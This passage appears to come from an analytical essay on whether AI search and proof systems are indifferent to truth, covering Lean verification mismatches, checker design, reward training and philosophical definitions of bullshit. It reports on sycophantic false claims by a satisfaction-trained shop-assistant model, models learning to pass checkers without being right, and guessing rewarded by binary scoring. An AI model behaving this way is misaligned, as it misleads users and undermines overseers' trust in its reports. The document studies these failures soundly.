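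Formalisation was not much more common among the most prominent claims. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) surveyed 38 families chosen because their problems are famous, and labelled the headline result as formalised in 19 of them. One of these is the claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems. The claim that no algorithm can decide whether an equation has a solution in fractions has no formalisation. The manuscripts claim both the symmetric and the general case of the Mahler conjectures, which concern the volumes of convex shapes, but Xie lists a formalisation only for the symmetric case. The labels record what the repository contains, and Xie did not run Lean to check any of the code.

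The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction the other two relied on. Lean rejects arguments broken by a wrong sign. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting statements.

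Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), drawing on *Scientific American*, credits outside experts. Either way, people or models reading the argument found it after publication.

Infobae also reports that OpenAI has since corrected further manuscripts whose errors invalidated their conclusions. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority that lack Lean proofs. The error rate is not yet known because reviewers have read only a fraction of the collection. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at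 30 manuscripts in his field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven of them relevant, and that only one had been formally verified.

In this release, OpenAI used Lean to label results but did not require formalisation for publication. It published formalised and unformalised results together and warned that some of the unformalised ones might contain errors. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, argued that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. That seems right for readers who want results they can rely on, though publishing only verified results would also have held back correct proofs that nobody had yet translated into Lean.

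### A valid proof of a different statement

Lean checks a formal statement, so to learn whether the theorem in a paper is true, someone also has to judge whether the two match. For example, the manuscript HyperbolicObstruction from OpenAI's collection requires a two-dimensional simplicial complex (a shape built from points, edges and triangles). Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeanReviewBench* that the Lean version leaves out this requirement, as OpenAI's documentation acknowledges.

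An example from a project on statistical learning, also in *LeanReviewBench*, shows how badly a small mismatch can matter. The theorem concerns a sequence of random quantities X_k. Its source requires that X_k have an average of zero given everything known at time k, and that its value become known at time k + 1. The first Lean version required its value to be known already at time k. But if a quantity is already known, its average given what is known is just its value, so

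$$X_k = \mathbb{E}[X_k \mid \mathcal{F}_k] = 0$$

where F_k stands for what is known at time k. The theorem thus covered only sequences of zeros. Lean had no reason to object, since the statement was true. The project later corrected it in a change titled "Fix vacuity in empirical-Bernstein CS".

Estimates of how common mismatches are vary widely. In *Paper2Lean* (2026), a system translated 20 research papers into Lean, and four experts judged 473 of 494 formal statements faithful to the sources. The other 21 all belonged to projects that Lean had accepted without gaps. People also make these mistakes. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), mathematicians formalised and reviewed 50 statements by hand, and a later audit by language models revealed mistakes in 11. For seven others, the audit found that the original paper had omitted an assumption,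 usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

If a Lean proof doesn't match the original theorem, it isn't evidence for all of that theorem, though the theorem may still be true. Similarly, a real source may not support the sentence that cites it.

Language models can do some of this matching, and their error rates can be put into the formula for J. *LeanReviewBench* contains 197 pairs of informal and formal statements, 87 of them matching and 110 not. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 82.7% correctly. Its reported scores imply that it passed 71 of the 87 matches (82%) and 18 of the 110 mismatches (16%), for a J of about 0.65. The researchers had searched project histories for likely errors, so the large share of mismatches can't be used to estimate how often they occur in general. A chain of checks that ends in Lean can thus have a nearly perfect last step and a much less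 reliable step just before it. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes an audit tool in which a language model judges whether the statements match and ordinary software checks whether the proof is complete. The tool sensibly reports the two results separately.

Even when the statements match, the formal proof may not be the one in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. The polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 whenever x is at least −1. A faulty proof of this factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asserts that neither factor can be negative. The factorization is wrong, since at x = 0 the product is −1 while p(0) is 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the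 translation might conclude that the original argument was sound.

They found the same kind of difference in OpenAI's announced solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. One lemma in the written proof bounds a function's derivatives up to order m using derivatives up to order m + 4 of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs derivatives up to order m + 5, so it is weaker. Another estimate differs in both content and method of proof.

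Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks that the Lean code does reflect a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Readers can rely on the Lean proof for the truth of the main theorem if the theorem's formal statement is faithful, but mathematicians cannot rely on it to reuse the lemma with order m + 4.

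The paper also argues that no computer program can resolve the ambiguities in mathematical prose in every case. This argument concerns the worst case. In *Paper2Lean*, 473 of 494 statements were faithful, which suggests that ordinary research papers are usually far from the worst case.

Mismatches can also arise when someone describes a proof to the public. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists, and called this part of a Millennium Prize problem. After the release of the Lean code, the blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objected that the code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the problem explicitly excludes unless further properties are proved. If the critic is right, the announcement could be misleading even if the formal proof has no errors.

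### Self-checking and shared errors

The simplest check is to have the model review its own answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had GPT-4 do this on school mathematics problems without outside information. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two, so it changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. GPT-3.5 improved from about 76% to 84% when the researchers used an answer key to stop it from revising correct answers, but a system in use doesn't have an answer key.

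Self-checking can work when the model answers a narrower question better than the original one. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues had a model draft an answer, write questions to test it, answer them separately and revise the draft. A model asked for politicians born in New York may list Hillary Clinton, but answer "Chicago" when asked directly where she was born. For biographies, the share of supported facts rose from about 56% to 71%, although the revised texts contained fewer facts.

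These models are old, and newer ones may review their work better. But a model that never learned a person's birthday has nothing to check its guess against. Comparing two guesses, as in the agreement test by Kalai and colleagues, helps only when the guesses differ.

Shared errors also weaken checkers that are separate programs. The example at the start of this section assumed that the checker passes 30% of the false claims that the system asserts. If developers measured that rate on random false claims, it may be far too low, because the checker receives only the false claims that the system has already failed to reject. In the example, the system asserts 7.2% of all false claims because of bad pages and 19.6% because of the model's memory. The table shows the results if the checker passes all the errors from one or both of these sources, 30% of any other errors, and 95% of true claims.

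| Checker | Asserts true claims | Asserts false claims | J | Listener's confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 27% | 0.61 | 77% |
| Errs independently | 84% | 8% | 0.76 | 91% |
| Reads the same bad pages | 84% | 13% | 0.71 | 86% |
| Shares the model's false memories | 84% | 22% | 0.62 | 79% |
| Does both | 84% | 27% | 0.57 | 76% |

A second copy of the model that runs the same searches could therefore be worse than no checker, because it would still block some true claims while passing every false one. Designers hope for the result in the second row, and they can get closer to it by giving the checker different sources, a different model, or a method such as calculation that needs neither sources nor a model. A system trained against a checker may also learn to pass the check without being right.

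Shared errors can also distort tests of checkers. In *LeanReviewBench*, GPT-6 Astra wrote the first version of the reference labels, and a human decided only the cases the model was unsure about. The best-scoring model, GPT-6.1 Sol, comes from the same company. If the two models make the same confident mistakes, the benchmark counts those mistakes as correct answers. The audit of the *Annals* statements had stronger safeguards against this. It used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, then Claude again, and the mathematicians reviewed every finding themselves before changing anything.

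## What search systems are rewarded for in training

The charge that these systems are indifferent to truth is partly about what they are built to do. Hicks, Humphries and Slater describe ChatGPT as designed to produce likely and convincing text. That is a fair description of pretraining, but developers then train models further with rewards. A reward is a number that a person or program assigns to a finished answer, and training adjusts the model's weights to make highly rewarded answers more likely.

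Developers of systems that search and cite have used three main kinds of reward: approval by human raters, a match with a known correct answer, and support from a source. The table shows how each would treat four possible answers to a factual question.

| Answer | Approval by a rater | Match with the known answer | Support from the cited page |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, and the page states it | Likely | Yes | Yes |
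| False, but the page states it | Likely, unless the rater knows better | No | Yes |
| True, but the page doesn't state it | Depends on whether the rater checks | Yes | No |
| "I don't know" | Less likely | No | Nothing to support |

Only a match with the known answer depends directly on the truth, and only if the answer key is right.

### Approval by human raters

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser. The models could search Bing, open links and save quotations, and they wrote their answers from the saved quotations.

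Raters compared two answers to the same question, each shown with its quotations. They judged how trustworthy the sources were and how well the sources supported each claim. They did not have to check facts independently, because that would have been difficult and subjective. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Unsupported information was first on the list of things for raters to weigh, but training used only their overall verdict on which answer was better.

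From about 16,000 of these comparisons, the researchers trained a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score r. The scores predict which of two answers a rater would prefer:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If one answer scores one point higher than another, raters should prefer it about 73% of the time. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one with the highest score. Raters preferred its answers 56% of the time over answers written by people using the same browser.

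WebGPT was also more truthful than GPT-3 without browsing on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. But when asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish would bring success, it replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure encourages a model to pick references that raters will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. Raters saw only the quotations that the model had saved. If the model saved one favourable study and left out three that contradicted it, a rater who didn't know the field would have had no reason to mark the answer down.

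### Supported answers that were false

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system that had to support each answer with an exact quotation from a page found through Google. Raters judged whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They also chose which of two answers they preferred. DeepMind trained the reward model on all these judgments. Both the raters and the reward model received the quotation without the rest of the page.

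With the best settings for each set of questions, raters found 80% of answers to short factual questions both plausible and supported, and 67% of answers to requests for explanations. The system could reply "I don't know" whenever the reward model scored its best answer below a threshold. When it declined about 30% of questions, these figures rose to about 90% and 80% of the answers it gave. The reward model's score was therefore a useful guide to when the system should decline, although training had always pushed the model to answer.

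The results on TruthfulQA were much worse:

| | Plausible and supported | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, without search | not measured | 31.0% | 82.2% | 21.2% |
| GopherCite | 59.3% | 22.4% | 96.9% | 22.2% |

GopherCite gave fewer true answers than the underlying model, probably because it evaded questions less often and evasive answers count as true. The share of answers that were both true and informative hardly changed. Yet raters judged well over half of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that firemen burn the houses, and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

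Menick and colleagues concede that rewarding support is not enough to make answers true, and they identify a reason why better raters would solve only part of the problem. If no page states that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, the system has nothing to quote for the true answer but can still find a quotation for the false one. A reward for support then favours the false answer. In the terms used for J, such a reward favours truth only where sources state true claims more often than false ones.

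They also don't try to ensure that the model based its answer on the quotation. The model can therefore be rewarded for choosing an answer first and then finding a quotation that fits it.

### Rewards for the correct answer

More recent search agents often learn from questions with known answers. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) let a model alternate between reasoning and searching until it gave a final answer. A program then compared that answer with the known one and gave a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else.

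This reward gives no credit for searching, but the model learned to search more often during training, presumably because searching led to more correct answers. The researchers excluded the retrieved text from the training calculation, so the model learned which queries and answers to produce without learning to imitate the pages it read. After this training, a Qwen model with seven billion weights got an average of 43.1% right across seven collections of questions. A version trained with the same kind of reward but no search got 27.6%, and a version without this training that was given retrieved passages got 30.4%.

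Other agents are trained with variations on this reward. *R1-Searcher* (2025) trains a model first to use the search tool and then to answer questions with it. *ReSearch* (2025) adds a reward for following the required format and replaces exact match with F1, which scores the word overlap between the model's answer and the answer key. This is fairer to correct answers that are worded differently from the key, but it can also reward false ones. If the key is "14 July 2024", the answer "14 July 2023" matches two of the three words and scores about 0.67, while "I don't know" scores 0.

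A reward for the final answer is also the same whether the model found the answer on a page, remembered it or guessed. It doesn't reward the model for citing the page it used. Khan and Bhuyan detected no reliable improvement in citation faithfulness in three agents trained this way.

Developers can reward citations or admissions of ignorance directly. The reward in *SelfCite* comes closer to measuring faithfulness than a reward for support does. OpenAI's reward for admitting that a task could not be completed may explain part of gpt-5-thinking's improvement over o3 when tools failed, though the two models differ in other ways.

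### When guessing pays

If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so a model maximizes its expected score by always guessing. Kalai and colleagues make this argument about the tests that developers use to compare models. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The argument also applies to Search-R1's reward, which uses the same scoring.

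Their remedy is to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and to state the confidence threshold t in the instructions. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is c, the expected score for answering is

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above 0 only if c is greater than t. With t = 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the paper's text gives 2, but its formula gives 3). A model that is 60% confident should expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should decline. At 90% it should expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so it should answer.

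The choice of scoring can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 50 questions and a 30% chance on each of the other 50.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if errors are free | Score if errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | −60 |
| Answers only above 75% confidence | 45 | 5 | 50 | 45 | 30 |

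A developer who counts only right answers would choose the first system, although 40% of its answers are wrong, compared with 10% of the second's.

Guessing without a penalty is still different from indifference to truth. A model maximises its score by giving the answer most likely to be true, and a system that found better evidence would score higher. But this scoring treats a well-founded answer and a lucky guess alike, and the difference matters a great deal to a reader who sees both stated in the same way.

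The incentive to guess doesn't fully determine what a model does. Search-R1 was never rewarded for declining to answer, yet it declined about half the questions in one of Khan and Bhuyan's collections, perhaps because their prompt restricted it to the passages provided.

Penalizing errors also requires the model to have some idea of how likely it is to be right. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model's probabilities matched its accuracy well after pretraining but less well after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can therefore make the estimates that the penalty relies on less accurate.

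### What training for satisfaction did to an assistant

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested whether training on human feedback makes a model's statements depend less on what it takes to be true. They first asked the model a multiple-choice question and took the probability it gave to a statement as its belief, p. They then recorded whether it claimed the statement was true (y = 1) or false (y = 0) when talking to a user. Their Bullshit Index is

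$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

where r is the correlation between belief and claim. If the model claims what it believes, r is near 1 and the index is near 0. If its claims are unrelated to its beliefs, the index is near 1. A consistent liar has an r near −1 and also gets an index near 0, which fits Frankfurt's view that a liar pays attention to the truth.

The index compares a model's claims with its beliefs, while J compares its claims with the facts. A model that sincerely repeats false memories could therefore have an index near 0 and a J of 0 or below.

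In the main experiment, the model played a shop assistant. A customer wanted a product with a certain feature but could see only the prices, while the assistant's input listed the products' features. The researchers varied whether the cheapest product had the feature, lacked it or had no information about it. They compared small Llama models before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. These are the results for Llama-3-8b:

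| What the assistant's input showed | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |

J, calculated from the first two rows, fell from about 0.76 to 0.30. A customer who was 50% confident that the feature existed should have become 88% confident after the original model claimed it did, but only 59% confident after the trained model made the same claim. The Bullshit Index rose by about 0.29, while more than 80% of the trained model's responses received the top satisfaction rating. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model became less committed to reporting the truth but mostly did not become confused about it.

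None of the main experiments included retrieval, but the assistant had the product facts in its input, much as a search system has a passage after a successful search. When the input showed that the product lacked the feature, the assistant often contradicted that information. In the formula for J, this would be a fall in f, the chance that an answer follows a passage once the system has found it. A system that searches well could fail in the same way if its training rewarded pleasing answers.

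Some of the paper's other figures are less reliable. It reports an index of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, but the correlations printed beside them, −0.48 and −0.13, would give 0.52 and 0.87. Correlations of −0.048 and −0.013 would match the reported indices, which suggests a misplaced decimal point. That test also included only products with a stated weakness, so the models' beliefs may have varied too little for a correlation to be informative.

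### Whether truth plays any part

DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that training on human feedback creates "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient". This means that changing an answer from false to true would not change its reward, so training would not push the model towards the truth. In DeVilling's account, raters prefer complete and confident answers, so the model learns to sound as if it knows. One example is a model that estimates when a package will arrive without access to any shipping data.

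Comparing how often raters approve true answers and otherwise similar false ones tests whether truth affects the reward. If approval gives a reward of 1 and disapproval gives 0, and raters approve 80% of true answers and 60% of false ones, a true answer gets 0.2 more on average. Truth has no effect only if the two rates are equal, which is likely only where raters can't tell true answers from false ones. WebGPT's raters could compare claims with quotations, and their instructions told them to consider unsupported information first, so truth probably had some effect there. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that training on human feedback has reduced some false output, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

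In the shop experiment, true answers may have earned less reward than false ones. A customer who can't see a product's features has no immediate reason to doubt a false "yes", and is likely to be disappointed by a true "no". If raters approve 80% of the false answers and 50% of the true ones, training pushes the model away from the truth. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) similarly argues that reward models that favour long and confident answers can teach a model to invent details.

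DeVilling's claim is about human feedback and does not hold for every way developers train search systems. Search-R1 gets a reward of 1 for an answer that matches the answer key and 0 for one that does not, so its reward depends directly on truth wherever the key is correct. A system trained on both human approval and correct answers would have both incentives, and which one prevailed could depend on the kind of question.

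Even a reward for correct answers may not fix the wording problem that DeVilling describes. Suppose a model answers 50 questions with 70% confidence and gets 35 right. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but if it writes "The answer is X" every time, readers get no warning that 15 of the answers are wrong. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose would stop these answers, but it would still allow the same wording for an answer at 76% confidence as for one at 99%.

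Rewarding correct answers also requires someone to know them already. There is no answer key for a long report on an unsettled medical question, so developers have to judge it at least partly by whether raters approve of it or whether its cited sources support it. The raters may know less about the subject than the people who wrote those sources, and they see only the evidence that the system cites.

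## Should the charge of indifference fall on the model, the system or the provider?

When a search system gives a false answer, the fault may lie with the model that wrote it, with the surrounding parts that let it through, or with the company that chose those parts and the training rewards. Hicks, Humphries and Slater mainly accuse the model of indifference to truth, and they give three arguments that connecting it to a database or a search engine would not change their verdict.

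### The arguments about databases

One argument for the charge of indifference is that connected models still make mistakes. Hicks and his co-authors cite tests from 2023 in which ChatGPT, connected to the calculation service Wolfram Alpha, improved only moderately on simple maths questions and still regularly got them wrong, especially those with several steps. Models connected to search engines still tended to give fake information unless they had very specific instructions. Systems have improved a great deal since then, but the inference from mistakes to indifference was weak even in 2023. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too high is inaccurate, but its reading still depends on the user's weight. The charge needs evidence that the answer would have been the same whatever the facts.

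They also argue that the model uses a database by the same word prediction it uses for everything else. It turns the user's question into a query by estimating what such a query would look like, then predicts an answer from the results, so the query can be wrong or the answer can misstate the results. Both errors occur, and in the formula for J they lower h, the chance that a search finds something relevant, and f, the chance that the answer follows what was found. But they don't lower either chance to zero. When Lewis and colleagues gave their system a newer copy of Wikipedia, most of its answers about office-holders changed to match, and the copy was different because the facts had changed.

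The remaining argument, from Hicks and his co-authors, is that a connected model uses the database to make its responses more convincing, and makes no real attempt to pass on the information in it. Evidence that answers follow documents can't refute this, because a salesman can copy true facts from a brochure just to sound well informed. Testing the claim requires cases where the convincing answer and the informative answer differ. OpenAI's tests with missing images and broken tools provided such cases, and o3 did far worse on them than the GPT-5 models. The argument therefore describes some systems well and others badly.

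Hicks, Humphries and Slater also leave room for a different verdict on systems. They doubted that OpenAI's plan to reduce errors by training models to reason step by step would solve the problem completely, and added that the result might be "some broader form of AI" rather than a large language model. If training in reasoning can turn a language model into something else, adding a search engine and a proof checker presumably can too. But if every system that responds to the facts counts as a broader form of AI, the claim that language models are indifferent to truth becomes true by definition and no longer applies to the products people use.

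### Fisher's definition

Sarah Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, argues that language models can bullshit but don't have to. She starts from a problem with applying Frankfurt's idea to machines. A speaker normally counts as having said something only if she had the right intentions. Wind in the trees can sound like "shhh", and stones on a beach can happen to spell "hi", but neither has said anything. If a language model has no intentions, it may not be saying anything either, in which case it can't be indifferent to the truth of what it says.

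Her solution is to define "mindless bullshitting" without mentioning mental states. It means responding to a request for facts with a statement without first assessing whether that statement is true. A bare model does this whenever it answers a factual question, even when it correctly names Paris as the capital of France.

A system can avoid the charge of indifference in several ways. It can check a draft against other sources and remove or flag the doubtful parts. It can recognise a factual question early and return a list of links, or pass the question to software such as Wolfram Alpha. Fisher also allows retrieval, where the user receives a statement the system found instead of one the model generated freely. Most current search products fall between retrieval and free generation, since the model writes its own sentences with the retrieved passages in its input.

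Fisher's own example shows how hard it can be to tell from outside whether a check took place. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, a former British prime minister, fell into a pond. She knew of no such incident, but ChatGPT placed it at an event in the countryside in the summer of 1992, with laughing onlookers and photographers. When she used the same prompt in November, ChatGPT replied that there was no record of it. It seemed to her that ChatGPT had begun checking its answers, but she notes that other users could still get false accounts from similar prompts. The change could also have come from further training that taught the model to decline such questions without checking the particular answer.

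The definition doesn't require the sources to be good or the answers to be true. Fisher considers a system that assesses its statements and releases only the false ones. She thinks it would be doing something like lying rather than bullshitting. This agrees with the negative J of a consistent liar.

She deliberately uses "large language model" for both the model and the application built on it, so her conclusion that a language model can stop bullshitting is, in the terms used here, about systems. Hicks, Humphries and Slater could accept that conclusion and still hold that the model inside the system is as indifferent to truth as before. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "language model" covers.

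### A check that changes nothing

Suppose a system drafts an answer, has a second program score it for truth, logs the score and releases the answer regardless. The system has assessed the content before issuing it, so it isn't bullshitting under a literal reading of Fisher's definition. But every user receives the same answer the model would have given on its own.

Elsewhere in the paper Fisher words the test more strictly, asking whether the system's output is "constrained by available information that would confirm or refute the content". The scoring program fails this test because its scores do not constrain the output.

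The table compares the two wordings for an invented model that asserts 70% of claims whether they are true or false. In this example, a search always finds a relevant page. The page states the claim 95% of the time if the claim is true and 10% of the time if it is false, and otherwise contradicts it.

| What happens to the draft | Assessed for truth? | Constrained by evidence? | True claims asserted | False claims asserted | J |
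|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released at once | No | No | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Scored, then released anyway | Yes | No | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Released or blocked by coin toss | No | No | 35% | 35% | 0 |
| Released only if the page states it | Yes | Yes | 66.5% | 7% | 0.595 |
| Released only if the page contradicts it | Yes | Yes | 3.5% | 63% | −0.595 |

In this example, the stricter wording separates the systems whose answers depend on the truth from those whose answers don't. It also gives the right result for the coin toss. That case shows that the power to block answers, which a swear-word filter also has, is not enough to make a system sensitive to truth.

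The stricter wording still allows only a yes or no answer. A check that examined every draft, passed all the true claims and blocked one false claim in a thousand would constrain the output, but it would raise J only from 0 to 0.0007. Fisher can reply that having a bad check is a different fault from having none, as an incompetent detective differs from one who never investigates. That seems right as a matter of words, but a user who wants to know how much to believe an answer needs the two rates.

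Both wordings can also disagree with J. The invented bare model from earlier had a J of 0.80 on well-known facts because its training text was mostly right about them. On Fisher's account it is bullshitting, because it checks nothing. A system has a J of 0 if it faithfully copies pages that repeat claims equally often whether they are true or false, but on her account it is not bullshitting. They disagree because her definition concerns the effort a system makes with each answer, while J measures the result across many answers. When a model uses search on only some questions, her verdict on it changes from one answer to the next.

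### Judging the output instead of the process

Some philosophers would avoid questions about process altogether. Wyatt, in *Output first*, a talk on this debate, reports three reasons that David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan gave in 2025 for judging the outputs themselves:

- Models trained to be correct appear to track the truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent. Their outputs can still be false, exaggerated, illogical, shallow or falsely profound.
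- A human bullshitter could have cared about the truth, but it is highly contentious whether a language model could. Judging outputs avoids treating the machine as a person.
- Hicks, Humphries and Slater's account makes everything a language model produces bullshit. An account based on outputs can condemn some answers and not others.

Jeremy Wyatt illustrates the last reason with two cases. In one, ChatGPT lists five articles on a philosophical theory of truth, none of which exist. In the other, Claude reviews a draft paper and finds serious flaws that the author had missed. Most people would call only the list bullshit. Wyatt concedes that these reasons aren't decisive, because a better account of the process might also distinguish the two cases.

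Wyatt's own definition builds on work by Florian Cova, who describes bullshit as something that seems valuable at first but turns out on inspection to be empty. Cova's example is a waiter who describes sardines in oil as "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence". In Wyatt's simpler version, an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims.

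This definition works well for the invented articles but has trouble with lucky guesses. A model that picks a birthday at random will be right about once in 365 attempts, and that answer furthers the aim of learning the date. By Wyatt's definition it isn't bullshit, although the model produced it in the same way as the wrong ones. Frankfurt compared bullshit to a counterfeit because the fault could lie in how it was made, and an account based only on outputs leaves out that kind of fault.

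The word "any" also makes the definition very lenient. The waiter's phrase tells the diner that the dish comes from the sea, which helps a little in choosing dinner, so Wyatt's definition may not cover even this example. A long report with nine invented details and one useful fact could also fall outside the definition, unless each assertion is judged separately.

Wyatt does take the process into account when he defines bullshitting, as distinct from bullshit. Something is bullshitting when it carries out a process that produces bullshit more often than not. On the SimpleQA questions described earlier, 76% of the answers that o4-mini gave were wrong, compared with 54% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, so both would qualify. But gpt-5-thinking-mini often replied that it didn't know. If those replies count as outputs but not as bullshit, its share of bullshit falls to 26% and it no longer qualifies.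 Applying Wyatt's definition also requires deciding whether to assess the model or the system, because a model that would usually produce bullshit on its own might rarely do so with a search engine and a checker.

### What the parts are for

Hicks, Humphries and Slater rely on the idea that ChatGPT's function is to imitate human speech. In *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, Routledge (2025) tries to answer them on those terms. He argues that their critique has implausible implications and is incoherent in its broader aims, and that we can learn something from its failure about what language models are for. He draws on two philosophical accounts of function, one by Larry Wright and one by Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas.

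Wright argued in 1973 that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, so pumping is the function. On this account, a search tool's function depends on why developers keep it. Its function is to supply correct information if they keep it because it leads to more correct answers, but to impress users if they keep it because links make answers look trustworthy.

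Hicks, Humphries and Slater also compare ChatGPT's development to artificial selection, and suggest that such a process can give a program something like an intention. By the same reasoning, a model trained to search because searching leads to correct answers, as Search-R1 was, acquires something like an intention to find them. The shop assistant trained on customer satisfaction would acquire an intention to please. So the argument from selection can support either verdict, depending on what the training rewarded.

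Houkes and Vermaas tie an artefact's function to a plan for using it, which designers work out and communicate to users. A company that presents its product as a research assistant gives people a plan in which they ask questions and rely on the answers. When the product gives a made-up reference, it has malfunctioned, as a kettle does when it fails to boil water.

Neither account shows that a system is sensitive to truth. A broken thermometer still has the function of measuring temperature, but its readings no longer depend on the temperature. An argument from function can rebut the claim that a system by design has nothing to do with truth, but only tests can establish whether its answers depend on the facts.

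Routledge also presents evidence that calling the technology bullshit is counterproductive in education, because it undermines efforts to reduce harm and hides possible benefits. In *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (Routledge, 2025), an article for a wider audience, he asks for concepts that target specific kinds of output or use. "Post-rationalization" and "fabricated citation" are such concepts, and a developer can tell from them what to fix.

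### A careless reporter and a strict desk

Suppose a newspaper reporter makes up details whenever he is short of them. The paper's fact-checkers phone every source he names and cut whatever they can't confirm. The reporter is a bullshitter, but readers can rely on the published story because the fact-checkers would probably have cut any false claim. He is still at fault for making things up, but it would be wrong to condemn the paper for it.

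Checking at a newspaper has limits that also apply to search systems. If the desk checks names and dates but not descriptions, the published descriptions are as careless as the reporter. If it checks only one story in ten, the other nine don't benefit. The reporter may also learn which inventions the desk tends to miss, as may a model trained against a checker. The whole can also be worse than one of its parts. An editor who wants clicks can put a false headline on a careful reporter's story, and a company can instruct a model never to decline a question when the model would otherwise have declined.

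Philosophers have long argued about parts and wholes using John Searle's 1980 thought experiment, the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for answering one set of Chinese symbols with another. People outside take the answers for those of a Chinese speaker. Searle concludes that following a program isn't enough for understanding. According to the systems reply, the man doesn't understand Chinese but the whole room does, including the rulebook and the stores of symbols. Searle answers that if the man memorised everything and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

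Searle's answer may show that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but it doesn't show that the room's output is independent of the facts. Suppose a telephone in the room delivered up-to-date reports in Chinese, and the rulebook included instructions for using them. The man would understand these symbols no better than the others, yet the room's answer about who won last night's match would depend on who won. Searle considered a similar addition, a camera that feeds more symbols into the room, and rightly noted that the man would learn nothing about what it showed. Like Hicks, Humphries and Slater's point about word prediction, his point concerns what happens inside one part of the system, and the output of the whole can still vary with the world.

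If indifference is an attitude, Searle's argument would suggest that neither the model nor the system can have it, since both lack a mind. But if a system's indifference means that its output doesn't depend on the facts, a system can avoid it even if none of its parts understands anything.

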